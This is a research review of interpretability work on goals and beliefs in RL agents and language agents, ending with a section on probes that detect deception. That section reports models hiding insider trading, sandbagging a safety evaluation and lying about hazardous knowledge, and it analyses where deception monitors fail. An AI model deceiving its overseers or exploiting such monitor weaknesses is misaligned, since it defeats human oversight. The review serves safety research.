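### A maze network that goes for the cheese or the corner

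Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for a goal more directly. The network they studied has no memory and chooses each move from an image of the whole maze. Langosco and colleagues had trained it with cheese always in the top right five-by-five region. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right.

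The network's choice between the cheese and the corner was partly predictable. In about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the two diverge, always predicting "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time, while a simple regression using three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The network was more likely to pursue cheese that was closer in a straight line, even after accounting for walking distance.

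About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels had high activations at the cheese's position. Mini and colleagues replaced these activations with ones from other mazes. The network's preferred move where the paths split changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the choice mainly through the cheese's position, though they also carry something else.

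The researchers could also redirect the network by setting one activation out of 32,768 to a high value. The network then often walked to the place they had marked instead of to the real cheese. But this worked best for places near the route to the top right corner, and the network didn't always go to the marked place, just as it didn't always go to real cheese. With the cheese removed, the average probability per step of walking straight to the marked square was 0.647 in 13-by-13 mazes. Editing all 11 channels raised it to 0.695. At 0.695 per step, the network would complete a ten-step path without a detour less than 3% of the time. Moving the real cheese worked better than any of these edits, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found.

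Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations, but the channels could equally hold a belief about where the cheese is, since a network trained to avoid cheese would need the same information. Chalmers distinguishes representing something from wanting it in this way. A test modelled on the lamp maze could separate the two. Suppose training had rewarded the network for reaching the cheese in some mazes and avoiding it in others. If the channels hold a belief about the cheese's position, editing them should draw the network toward the edited position in the first kind of maze and away from it in the second.

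Another of their experiments fits the belief interpretation. They computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations in a maze without cheese from its activations in the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector from the activations made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, and it often behaved as if the maze had none. Adding the vector had no effect. If the vector encoded how strongly the network pursues cheese, adding it should have made the network more likely to go for the cheese. If it encodes the presence of cheese at a certain place, adding it when cheese is already there adds no new information.

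### Subgoals learned from other agents' behaviour

The researchers had to work out the goal afterward for both of these networks. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) knew the goals in advance because they had assigned them. They wrote expert agents that visited colored locations in a given order, and recorded what each agent saw and did. They then trained a transformer from scratch to predict the next action in these recordings, which contained no rewards or goal labels. The goal is a hidden variable because the transformer has to infer from an expert's moves which location the expert is heading for.

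A linear probe could read the expert's current subgoal from the residual stream. The probability it gave to the correct subgoal rose as the model saw more of the expert's moves. It also rose across layers up to the fourth of six, then stayed high. This test is cleaner than the earlier one with three cooperating agents, because those agents' destinations were not fixed at the start. The rise with more observed moves suggests that the model updates a belief state, but the researchers did not compare the decoded probabilities with the exact belief.

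To use the subgoals for control, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a small matrix U for each subgoal g, kept the transformer frozen, and changed the residual stream e at one layer:

e ← e + U_g e

When the researchers switched these controllers on in the right order, the model completed most of a set of new tasks with longer sequences of subgoals, in orders it had never seen. The controllers worked best in the middle of the network, although the probe could still read the subgoal in the last layer. They suggest that turning a subgoal into a particular move takes several layers, so a change near the output comes too late to affect most of that computation. A layer where a goal is easy to read may therefore be a poor place to change it.

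Success with a trained controller is weaker evidence than success with a probe's own direction, because the researchers trained each matrix to produce the right actions. The matrix may therefore have added some skill at reaching the subgoal instead of only selecting one the model already represented.

Their next step needed no goal labels at all. They trained a second network, the metacontroller, to produce the controllers itself while predicting the experts' actions. At each step it could keep its current controller code z or replace it with a new proposal z̃:

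z_t = β_t z̃_t + (1 − β_t) z_{t−1}

The old code stays when the gate β is near 0, and a new one replaces it when β is near 1. The training didn't specify when the gate should open, but it learned to open almost exactly when the expert moved on to a new subgoal. Individual codes came to mean things like "go to blue". During this training, the metacontroller had access to the whole recording, including what the expert did later. The method also depended on freezing the transformer, because when both networks trained together, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the very beginning.

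Kobayashi and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to choose codes instead of individual actions. The agent earned a reward only if it completed an entire sequence of subgoals, which the pretrained model did by chance about once in a million attempts. Reinforcement learning over actions therefore failed, while learning over codes reached a high success rate. The method is useful for interpretability because it can find goals that nobody has labeled. But these tasks were designed with clearly separate subgoals, and less orderly tasks might not divide so well.

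### Why a target in training doesn't settle the goal

An agent's competence is better evidence of its world model than of its goal. Richens and Everitt proved that capable agents must learn how their environment works, but the proof takes the agent's goal as given, as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out. If a training environment rewards two goals equally, the agent may learn either, and in other environments it may competently pursue the wrong one. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The maze network is an example, since going to the cheese and going to the top right both worked in training.

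How an agent perceives its environment can affect which goal it learns. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) trained agents in an environment called "cheese on a dish", where the two objects usually appeared together and only the cheese earned reward. It varied how many input channels showed the dish. Agents were fairly resistant to learning the wrong goal when each object had one channel. When the dish had extra channels, agents trained by the standard method were much more likely to pursue it, although the reward had not changed.

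In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how goals generalize in 108 agents in small mazes. Each agent learned to reach an object of a certain color and shape, such as a red cross. Most were then trained on another object. The researchers tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, including colors and shapes it had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first.

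The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and predicted that the agent would prefer the object with the higher score. The prediction was right for 89.7% of pairs not used to fit the scores. Shape usually mattered more than color, probably because of how this type of image network learns. Agents continued to value features of their first goal after training on a second, even when the second goal lacked those features. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature.

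To explain this, the researchers built a model of how values change in training. The value of an object is v = φ·Sw, where φ lists its features, w holds ten learned numbers, and S describes how noticeable each feature is and which ones the agent tends to confuse. Training on a goal object changes w until that object's value reaches a fixed level, 1/τ:

w_new = w + [(1/τ − φ·Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

Suppose all features are equally noticeable, w starts at zero, and the fixed level is 2. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 1 each. A black cross then already has a value of 1 because of its shape, so training on it next adds only 0.5 each to black and cross.

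| Training | Red | Black | Cross | Value of a red cross | Value of a black cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

In this simplified case, an agent whose latest training rewarded only black crosses still chooses a red cross over a black one 62% of the time. Anyone who looked only at the second stage, where the agent reliably goes to black crosses, would predict that it would choose the black one.

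The full model, fitted to 298 agents, predicted preferences better than a version that considered only the last stage of training. It also worked for agents trained in two stages when it was fitted only to agents trained in one. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order has a small effect overall. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, with one network design and one kind of maze.

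They also did not look inside the agents, so we don't know whether a probe could find anything that corresponds to the values in their model. A probe on an agent trained to reach red crosses would probably find both the color and the shape of the object ahead, since the image network has to process both, and in the training mazes both would predict where the agent goes. To learn which one the agent pursues, a researcher would have to separate them, for example by placing a red ring and a blue cross in the same maze, and then edit the agent's representation of each feature in turn. Similarly, the multi-step plans that *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* decodes from a language model may not be what the model pursues, and language models have usually gone through many more stages of training.

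## Do language agents know the state of their task, and do they act on it?

A customer-service agent that refunds the wrong order may have lost track of which order the customer meant, or it may have kept track and still chosen the wrong action. The mistake looks the same in both cases, but a better memory would fix only the first. To tell these failures apart, researchers compare what they can decode about a language agent's situation with what the agent then does.

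### Tracking a situation described in text

Early studies disagreed about whether language models keep track of a situation. *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (Li, Cao and Cheung, 2024) describes one group that accurately recovered the state of objects in a text from a model's activations, and another that got negative results on a similar but harder task. Li, Cao and Cheung think the tasks differed in how much of the situation the model needed. Suppose a text describes a key and other objects moving between boxes, and the only question is how many objects each box contains. A model can answer by keeping one count per box, and a probe for the key's location would then find nothing.

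They tested this idea with a planning task called RePlace. The model reads where some objects start in a row of containers, where they should end up and which moves the agent has already made, then writes the remaining moves. The text doesn't update the arrangement after each move, so the model has to work it out. The probes looked for three levels of detail:

- the full arrangement, which is enough to predict the result of any move;
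- the facts that determine how good each move is, such as which containers the agent still has to visit;
- the facts that determine only the best move, such as which object comes next and in which direction it lies.

Fine-tuning on the task raised the success rate of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 3% to 88%. Models that could do the task tended to keep the facts that mattered for the goal and lose detail about the full arrangement. Pretrained models that performed near chance kept none of the three levels well.

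This could explain much of the disagreement. But Li, Cao and Cheung took activations only from the last token, where the model chooses its next move. The model can still use facts missing from those activations by attending to earlier tokens. The facts about the best move also nearly identify the move itself, so finding them is better evidence of a plan than of a belief.

### Maps and plans in a visible grid

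Two later studies directly compare a decoded belief with the agent's actions. Both use gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, and show it the entire grid as text before every move. These experiments can therefore show whether a model reads and uses the information it is given, but not whether it remembers or infers what it cannot see.

The first study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also tried to test partial observability, using grids covered in fog that cleared only within three squares of the agent. The model walked into walls, retraced its steps and headed for known dead ends, even with its past moves in the prompt. GPT-5.1-Thinking, then a frontier model, avoided the walls but made the other two mistakes. Both models reasoned almost entirely about their current position. The researchers couldn't tell whether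 the models lacked the ability to reach the goal or weren't pursuing it, so they returned to fully visible grids.

There, the model chose an optimal move 97% of the time on seven-by-seven grids and 79% of the time on fifteen-by-fifteen grids. The probes predicted what was on a given square from the square's coordinates and activations from the last few tokens before or after the model's reasoning. A probe with a hidden layer was up to 75.7% accurate before reasoning, while a linear probe was 39.1% accurate on grids of the same size.

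The researchers conclude that the model encodes the map nonlinearly, but their linear probe could not have decoded the map even if the model stored the goal's coordinates linearly. The probe adds a score from the activations to a score from the coordinates, and the second score is the same for every grid. If the goal moves, the probe can only raise or lower its score for "goal" by the same amount on every square. Separate linear probes for each square would be a fairer test.

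The study then tests whether the model's wrong moves would be right on the map decoded from it. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map, which would be expected if the model were acting sensibly on a mistaken belief. The opposite pattern is just as strong. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, between 61% and 87%, depending on grid size, were right on the real grid. The moves fit the real grid (about 87%) better than the decoded map (82.5%), so the model must have better information about its surroundings than the probe recovered. A map with similar errors placed at random would show how many of the wrong moves would look right by chance.

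Reasoning lowered the probes' map accuracy from about 75% to 60%, but raised a decoder's accuracy at predicting the model's next move from 41.5% to 66.5%. For five or more moves ahead, the decoder did better before reasoning, though even then it got the first five moves all correct only 7.3% of the time. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the activations from representing the surroundings toward representing the immediate choice.

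They also patched activations between pairs of grids that called for different moves. Patching a single layer changed none of the moves in 456 runs. Patching all layers at once always changed the move if the patch covered the grid's tokens or the token just before the answer. The all-layer result is weak evidence about how the model represents the map, because replacing every layer's activations for the grid amounts to showing the model a different grid, and replacing them just before the answer amounts to copying a finished decision.

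### Measuring the gap

Okcu and colleagues put a number on the mismatch between belief and action. They take the agent's decoded belief b and the value v(s,a) of the state that action a leads to from state s. If the agent chose action a, the belief–action gap is

R = max_a′ Σ b(s) v(s,a′) − Σ b(s) v(s,a)

It is the value the agent loses by not taking the best action under its decoded belief.

Suppose the agent in the noisy T-maze has seen one "up" cue, so its belief that the reward is up is 0.8. Turning up is worth 3.18 on average and turning down 0.72. If the agent turns up, the gap is zero, even when the reward turns out to be down. If it turns down, the gap is 3.18 − 0.72 = 2.46. An agent that knew where the reward was would always get 4, which is 0.82 more than the average for turning up. Okcu and colleagues report this value of perfect information separately, because an agent can't be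 blamed for lacking information.

They applied this to a nine-by-nine grid with a key and a locked door, covering 3,194 decisions. Probes estimated the model's location, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. They inferred the values from the model's choices using inverse reinforcement learning, which fits values that make the observed actions likely. For the measurements before reasoning, they made the model answer immediately.

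| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief–action gap, all decisions | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Belief–action gap, states new to the probes | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of perfect information, all decisions | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Exact location decoded correctly | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Decoded location within one square | 95.5% | 60.8% |

After reasoning, the decoded belief was less accurate, but the model's actions matched it better. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps the model use information to choose actions rather than form a more accurate belief about the grid.

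They also tracked how each choice formed by cutting the reasoning short at up to 80 points in each of 1,276 decisions and making the model answer. The probability of the action it eventually chose rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred action stopped changing a median of 49% of the way through the reasoning. Where the researchers could find a sentence that committed to the action, it came a median of 523 tokens after that point.

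The point at which the model finishes deciding can be identified with certainty only in hindsight, not by monitoring the model as it reasons. The preferred action changed six times on average before it settled, and even an action with a probability above 0.9 had about a 9% chance of losing its lead later.

### Does the gap show a failure to act on beliefs?

A less precise probe can shrink the gap by itself. If the probe in the T-maze example had read 0.6 instead of 0.8, turning up would be worth 2.36 and turning down 1.54, so the gap for the same wrong turn would fall from 2.46 to 0.82. The grid-world probes became much less precise after reasoning, so part of the improvement may come from the measurement. The table supports this, since the value of perfect information rose by about half as much as the gap fell. For states that the probes had not seen, the sum of the gap and the value of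 perfect information fell only from 0.700 to 0.670.

Perfect information should also have had no value here, because the grid in the prompt showed the model exactly where it was. The uncertainty comes from the model's reading of the grid, the probe's reading of the model, or both. The post-reasoning probe used only the last three reasoning tokens, while the model could still attend to the grid. On 15 states, the model always reported correctly whether there was a wall in each direction, while the probes were right between 73% and 100% of the time, depending on the direction. The model's reports came from a separate run, and it may have reread the grid to produce them, so they show that it could find the information but not that it had used it.

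The inferred values are another weak point. With four possible actions, the value model predicted only 29.2% of the agent's choices before reasoning and 45.2% after. It also assumes that the agent chooses with some randomness, favoring actions with higher values. If one of two actions is worth 1 more than the other, the value model predicts that the agent will pick the worse one 27% of the time. An agent that knew exactly where it was and chose this way would then show an average gap of 0.27. This randomness alone may therefore explain the gap of 0.268 after reasoning. Okcu and colleagues could check this by comparing each measured gap with the one their value model predicts.

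As a control, they trained the same kind of value model on the best actions instead of the agent's own. In a separate four-room grid, this raised its accuracy from 45.4% to 96.0%. They take this to mean that the agent's activations indicate the right choice more reliably than its behaviour does. But the training labels came from a planner that had already solved the grid. A value model that could read only the agent's approximate position from the activations could learn which way to go from these labels, even if the agent had never worked it out.

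Comparing the model's actions with its own reports does not require the value model. In the decisions where the researchers also collected reports, the model's preferred action changed 682 times, and only 14 of those changes coincided with a change in whether a report was correct. In 66 of 161 changes from a best move to a worse one, the model still answered all six questions about its situation correctly. In three other decisions, it reported that a direction was blocked and then moved that way. Something other than a mistake about these facts must explain those errors. But the six questions covered only the four neighboring squares, the key and the door, so a model could answer all of them correctly and still be wrong about which route leads to the goal.

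Changing the reasoning text had large effects on the model's choices. When Okcu and colleagues gave the model partial reasoning from a different decision, it assigned a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action from that decision and 0.13 to 0.17 to the action that went with its actual prompt. Adding one sentence that named the second-choice action as correct made the model switch in every case where it was less than 70% sure, and in 62.5% of cases where it was at least 95% sure. Adding a neutral sentence changed its choice in 9.6% of cases. Adding an action's direction to the activations produced the intended action in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random direction did. Replacing one layer's activations for up to 12 reasoning tokens redirected the choice in 20.8% of cases.

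The comparison is biased toward text because the added sentence directly states an answer, whereas the activation edits leave in place hundreds or thousands of other reasoning tokens, many of which may support the original action. Okcu and colleagues also chose where to edit based on a probe's ability to predict how settled the model was, not which action it would take. The results show that the model relies heavily on its written reasoning, but it may also use the beliefs in its activations, as the researchers acknowledge.

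### Agents that cannot see everything

Household games are a better test of belief. In ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does chores in a simulated home, the agent can't see what is in a cabinet or drawer until it goes there. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the correct way to update beliefs about where an object is. If a mug is equally likely to be in any of four places and the agent finds the first one empty, the probability for that place drops to zero and the others rise from 1/4 to 1/3. When the agent finds the mug, the probability for that place becomes 1. The paper's method stores these probabilities outside the language model, which can query them for a ranked list of places where an object might be.

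A researcher could use the same calculation to check a probe after every cabinet the agent opens. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) trains linear probes at different layers and time steps on Llama 2 agents in ALFWorld and in ScienceWorld, a game of simple science tasks. It finds that successful and failing runs begin to diverge at the third step, and it intervenes on the ScienceWorld agent at that step. Knowing that a run is going badly could be useful, but it doesn't show where the agent expects to find the mug.

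Agents that call software tools also work under partial observability, because they learn what is in a database only by querying it. Sun and Kazakov probed their Qwen3-32B customer-service agent for direct links between tool calls and for indirect links that run through other calls. For example, a user lookup might supply an order number, which leads to an item number that the agent needs for a refund. The probe for indirect links had an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.823 for predictions based only on the positions of the calls. This improvement was about twice as large as the one for direct links.

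The unlinked pairs in that test were easier to rule out, so the higher score doesn't mean that the model represents indirect links more strongly. The gain over position also varied across other task collections, from 0.161 where call order did little to predict the links to zero where the model wrote all its calls at once.

The probe reads activations from the end of each call, after the model has written the arguments, so it may detect a record of where a value came from rather than the knowledge that led the agent to use it. When Sun and Kazakov patched in activations from runs with different links, the probe's reading at a later call shifted slightly in the expected direction, but the agent's next tool call never changed. These links concern the agent's own past actions, which are all still in its context, so they are closer to a memory than to a belief about something hidden.

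Sobotka and colleagues studied games with real hidden variables, such as an opponent's strategy. Their main comparison lacks a baseline that they report in an appendix, a linear predictor trained on the game information in the prompt. This predictor did almost as well as the probe on the models' activations for only one variable, the opponent's strategy, which is nearly a count of past actions. It stayed near chance for the opponent's type, so the models had done some of the inference themselves.

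Sobotka and colleagues then calculated how much each model would have earned in the two-action game if it had always responded optimally to its decoded belief. It would have earned more than it actually did in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 got only 34.4% of the way from random play to optimal play, and responding optimally to its decoded belief would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap.

This is stronger evidence of a gap than the grid-world result because the payoffs are known and the answer isn't visible to the model. But the researchers' code, not the model, combined the belief with the payoffs. A model may encode that its opponent usually plays A and still miscalculate which response has the highest payoff, which would be more an arithmetic error than a failure to use the belief. The models may also choose without using this belief. In a version where they had to infer the opponent's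 type from its payoffs, the probes performed worst, yet the larger models chose the best response most often.

### When the memory is in writing

Many language agents keep written notes, which researchers can change without intervening on the model's activations. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) tested how much an agent relies on such notes in *Computation, Not Memory*. Their agent had to archive unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. It saw which files were locked only once, at the start. Background jobs then flipped individual locks, and after each flip the agent was told which file had changed but not whether it was now locked. The past events stayed in the prompt, so the agent could always work out the current state by counting flips.

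Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule. When it reasoned before each command, the rate fell to about 2%, whether or not its earlier reasoning stayed in the prompt. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from 15.2% to between 3% and 5%. Keeping earlier reasoning in the prompt helped when the agent answered without new reasoning. In episodes twice as long, it also helped when the agent reasoned before each command, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

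Notes can go out of date. Mouseli and Moayedi found 75 points where a note correctly listed a file as unlocked, then added an announcement that the file's lock had flipped. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 cases with its notes and only 10 without them. Fresh reasoning reduced the 31 errors to 21. In all 21, the same lock had also flipped earlier, which suggested that the model was mixing up the two announcements. Numbering the announcements roughly halved the errors.

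The agent's actions followed its current reasoning closely. When the researchers replaced that reasoning with reasoning written for a history that differed in one lock, the agent acted on the replacement even though its own history contradicted it. Giving the agent an accurate table of all the locks did not help as much as letting it reason. Evidently, stating the facts correctly in the prompt is not enough to make these fairly small models act on them.

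In that experiment, the agent could ignore its notes and go back to the history. *ABBEL* (2025) removes the history. After each guess in Wordle, a game of finding a secret five-letter word, the model rewrites a short description of what it believes and chooses its next guess using only that description. A researcher can therefore read everything the model remembers about the game.

Removing part of an agent's notes is also a simple way to test whether the agent uses that part, and it is much easier than cleanly removing a single fact from a network's activations. In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026), agents keep a structured record instead of a transcript. In one ALFWorld task, the record includes the agent's location, the places it has searched and what it is carrying. For seven of the eight groups of fields, hiding the group significantly lowered success, by up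 to 36.1 percentage points.

A readable note can still misrepresent what the evidence supports. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, give the example of an agent that gets several timeouts from an online service and writes down that the service has failed. It then avoids the service, so it never sees the evidence that would correct the note. Their system, BeliefMem, stores several possible explanations, such as a failure and a temporary limit on requests, each with its own probability. When new evidence of strength Δ supports an explanation, its probability p becomes

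1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ)

up to a maximum of 0.99. An explanation at 0.7 rises to 0.85 after evidence of strength 0.5.

In ALFWorld, the BeliefMem agent succeeded 59.9% of the time, compared with 54.0% for the next best memory system and 22.4% with no memory. When the researchers planted false memories, BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many as a version that stored single conclusions.

Liao and colleagues describe these numbers as confidence scores rather than calibrated probabilities, and they are not a belief state in the strict sense. "The service has failed" and "the service is limiting requests" can both score 0.85, although at most one is the full explanation. If a timeout is equally likely under both, Bayes' rule leaves their relative odds unchanged, but this formula can raise both scores toward 0.99. A reader of the notes might mistake repeated evidence that timeouts are happening for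 strong evidence about their cause.

*Agent-BRACE* (2026) has the agent express its uncertainty in words, and trains the part that writes the belief together with the part that acts on it. In text-based games, the agent solved 78.5% of tasks, compared with 60.4% when an ordinary language-model summary replaced the written belief. Some of this difference may arise because the trained belief-writing part selects better information, not because it expresses uncertainty.

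Even correct probabilities don't always lead to better choices. In *Belief-State Engine*, giving a language model the exact posterior improved its returns on the tiger problem. But when Sobotka and colleagues put each model's decoded belief into its prompt, its choices changed considerably and its payoffs did not consistently improve.

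## Can decoding beliefs reveal deception?

An agent may also say something that doesn't match its beliefs in order to mislead someone. A monitor that could read those beliefs might catch this even when the text looks innocent. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. Deception doesn't always involve a lie, which is a statement the speaker believes to be false.

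Suppose an agent in the noisy T-maze has seen two "up" cues, so its belief that the reward is up is 0.94. It tells a partner who has seen no cues that the reward is down. To recognize this as deception, a monitor would have to read three things:

- what the agent takes to be true (the reward is probably up);
- what it thinks the partner believes (nothing definite before the message, and "down" after it);
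- whether it chose the message in order to give the partner that false belief.

An agent's message can contradict its own belief without deceiving its partner. If the agent and its partner have agreed to swap "up" and "down" so that a rival can't follow them, the contradictory message still gives the partner a true belief. The agent can also deceive without lying. After the cues "up, up, down", its belief in "up" is 0.8. If it truthfully reports only the last cue, the partner's belief in "up" falls to 0.2.

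### What the model takes to be true

Probes can separate true statements from false ones, although the early probes that Herrmann and Levinstein examined failed on negated sentences. Training a probe only on a model that answers honestly creates another problem, because the true answer is then also the answer the model gives, and the probe may learn to detect either one.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested truth probes when models answered falsely. Probes fitted only on contexts where the model complied had an AUROC near zero at the final layer. They ranked almost every pair of answers the wrong way round, as they would if they had learned to detect the model's answer instead of the truth. Probes fitted on both compliant and deceptive contexts reached an AUROC of 1.000, even on a model that had learned from reward to answer falsely. The model evidently still represented the truth, but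 finding it required labeled examples of the model answering falsely.

### What the model thinks others believe

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) studies how Mistral-7B represents the beliefs of characters in short stories. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. The researchers added a statement about what the pitcher contains, then trained linear probes to predict whether the statement was true and whether Noor would believe it.

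They probed the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. For Noor's belief, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate. Noor's belief depends on both whether the statement is true and whether she saw the swap. As in the lamp maze, a linear probe can't combine two such facts itself, so the model must have at least partly combined them already.

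Zhu and colleagues then steered Mistral along a direction for "the character believes this, but it is false". This raised its accuracy on questions about false beliefs from 33% to 66%, while random directions left it unchanged. Its accuracy on true beliefs fell from 95% to 85%. The results for a second model, DeepSeek-7B, are less convincing, because its accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47% to 74% but the share of stories for which it got both the true-belief and false-belief versions right rose only from 37% to 38%. Steering may mostly have pushed that model toward answers that contradict the facts.

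In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) worked out how a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model answers questions about characters' beliefs. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds. The model labels the characters, containers and drinks by order of appearance. To answer, it uses the labels of the character and the container to find the label of the matching drink, then uses that label to retrieve the drink's name.

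Activation patching tested this account using two stories, one whose answer was coffee, the second drink mentioned, and one whose answer was tea, the first drink mentioned. The researchers copied activations at the final token from the tea story into the coffee story. When they copied from layers after the 56th, the model answered "tea". When they copied from layers 34 to 52, it answered "beer", the first drink in the coffee story. Neither story alone leads to "beer", but the model would give that answer if the copied activations carried a label meaning "the first drink".

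If the text says that one character can see what the other does, the model forms another label and uses it to update the observer's beliefs. This is good causal evidence that a language model can separately track what different characters know. However, a deceptive model would have to track the beliefs of its user or overseer, and neither study tested whether a model does this.

### A probe for the intention to deceive

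In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) tried to detect the intent to deceive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes their method. Each training pair contains the same factual statement twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe, a logistic regression, learns to tell from the residual stream which instruction preceded the statement. It receives no activations from the statement's last five tokens, so its input might include "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the sentence true or false.

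The probe scores a new response by averaging its output over the response's tokens. The tests included a simulated trader that conceals its use of inside information, a model that deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation, and role-play in which a character has a reason to lie. The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses.

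Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce that catch rate only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe classifies a response by the average score of its tokens. After they corrected this, the catch rate on the role-play scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction must have raised the threshold, so the original one was flagging more than 1% of ordinary responses. The probe's ranking of responses, and so its AUROC, doesn't depend on the threshold.

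Natarajan and colleagues believe that such probes detect intent. They trained 2,000 probes in different ways and found that the choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of factual statements explained 2.5%. The probes therefore depend heavily on the instructions, but a probe that detected a persona, or a departure from normal instructions, would depend on them just as much.

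The mistakes that Natarajan and colleagues found point in that direction. The probe flagged many harmless responses that involved writing fiction. In another example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson with instructions to protect the company's reputation, even by omitting information. When the model truthfully answered a question about the 737 MAX, the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The researchers suggest that the probe may react when the model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie.

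### Where the scores fall

On ten datasets of deceptive and honest responses from Gemma 2, the same kind of probe had AUROCs between 0.374 and 0.984, averaging 0.689. It did best when the model had been told to convince the user of something false, and worst when the model was given a role that pressured it to deny a fact it knew. The best single replacement that Natarajan and colleagues found raised the average only to 0.721.

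Choosing a different probe for each dataset, with instructions aimed at a particular type of deception, raised the average to 0.797. That figure is somewhat inflated because each probe was chosen by its results on the test data. A fairer test used new datasets for 16 types of deception, and the matching probe beat the original one on 12. An organization that knows which type of deception it is worried about can therefore expect some benefit from a specialized probe.

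Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested probes on four kinds of lie told by a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The table compares a logistic probe trained on other data with one trained on examples of the same kind of lie.

| What the model lies about | AUROC, trained on other data | AUROC, trained on the same lie |
|---|---|---|
| Its own identity, such as whether it is human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
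| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

An AUROC of 0.13 means that the activations do separate the lies from the honest answers, but the probe usually ranks them in the wrong order. Reversing its output would raise the AUROC to 0.87. In that dataset, the lies deny having dangerous knowledge and the honest answers admit to it, so the probe may be responding to how harmful the answer sounds. A user would have to know what kind of lie to expect before deciding to reverse the output.

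The right-hand column doesn't prove that the model represents deception either. A probe trained on one kind of lie can use anything that distinguishes that kind of lie, including the difference between a denial and an admission. The probe in that column also read different activations, taken after a follow-up question about whether the response was deceptive.

Some of the labels may also be wrong. When Cooney and colleagues used another model to check the multiple-choice data for Llama 3.3, its results conflicted with 34% of the labels for lies and 13% of those for honest answers.

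There is little evidence yet on systems with several agents. Early attempts to detect agents told to collude, using a small Llama model, did only slightly better than chance. For monitors in use, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports that probes work well for detecting misuse of frontier models, but describes the Goldowsky-Dill probe as a proof of concept.

### Rare deception and false alarms

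Even an accurate probe raises mostly false alarms if deception is rare. Suppose 1 output in 10,000 is deceptive, and a probe catches 95% of deceptive outputs with a false positive rate of 1%. In a million outputs, 100 are deceptive, and the probe flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones. The total is 10,094 alarms, or about 106 for each deceptive output it catches.

This is the same Bayesian update as for a cue in the maze. The odds of deception start at 1 to 9,999. An alarm is 95 times as likely for a deceptive output as for an honest one, so it raises the odds to about 1 to 105. If the monitor caught only 73.2% of deceptive outputs, as in the corrected replication, there would be about 138 alarms for each correct one. If it also flagged 5% of honest outputs instead of 1%, which is plausible for a service where people write a lot of fiction, there would be nearly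 700.

A second stage of review can change this completely, as long as its errors differ from those of the first stage. Suppose the second stage confirms 90% of the real cases it receives.

| Monitor | Real cases flagged, out of 100 | False alarms | Alarms per real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe only | 95 | 9,999 | 106 |
| Second stage passes 1% of false alarms | 86 | 100 | 2.2 |
| Second stage passes 30% of false alarms | 86 | 3,000 | 36 |

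The last row shows what might happen if fiction caused errors in both stages. A second probe trained on similar data would probably make many of the same mistakes as the first, so a different kind of check is more useful.

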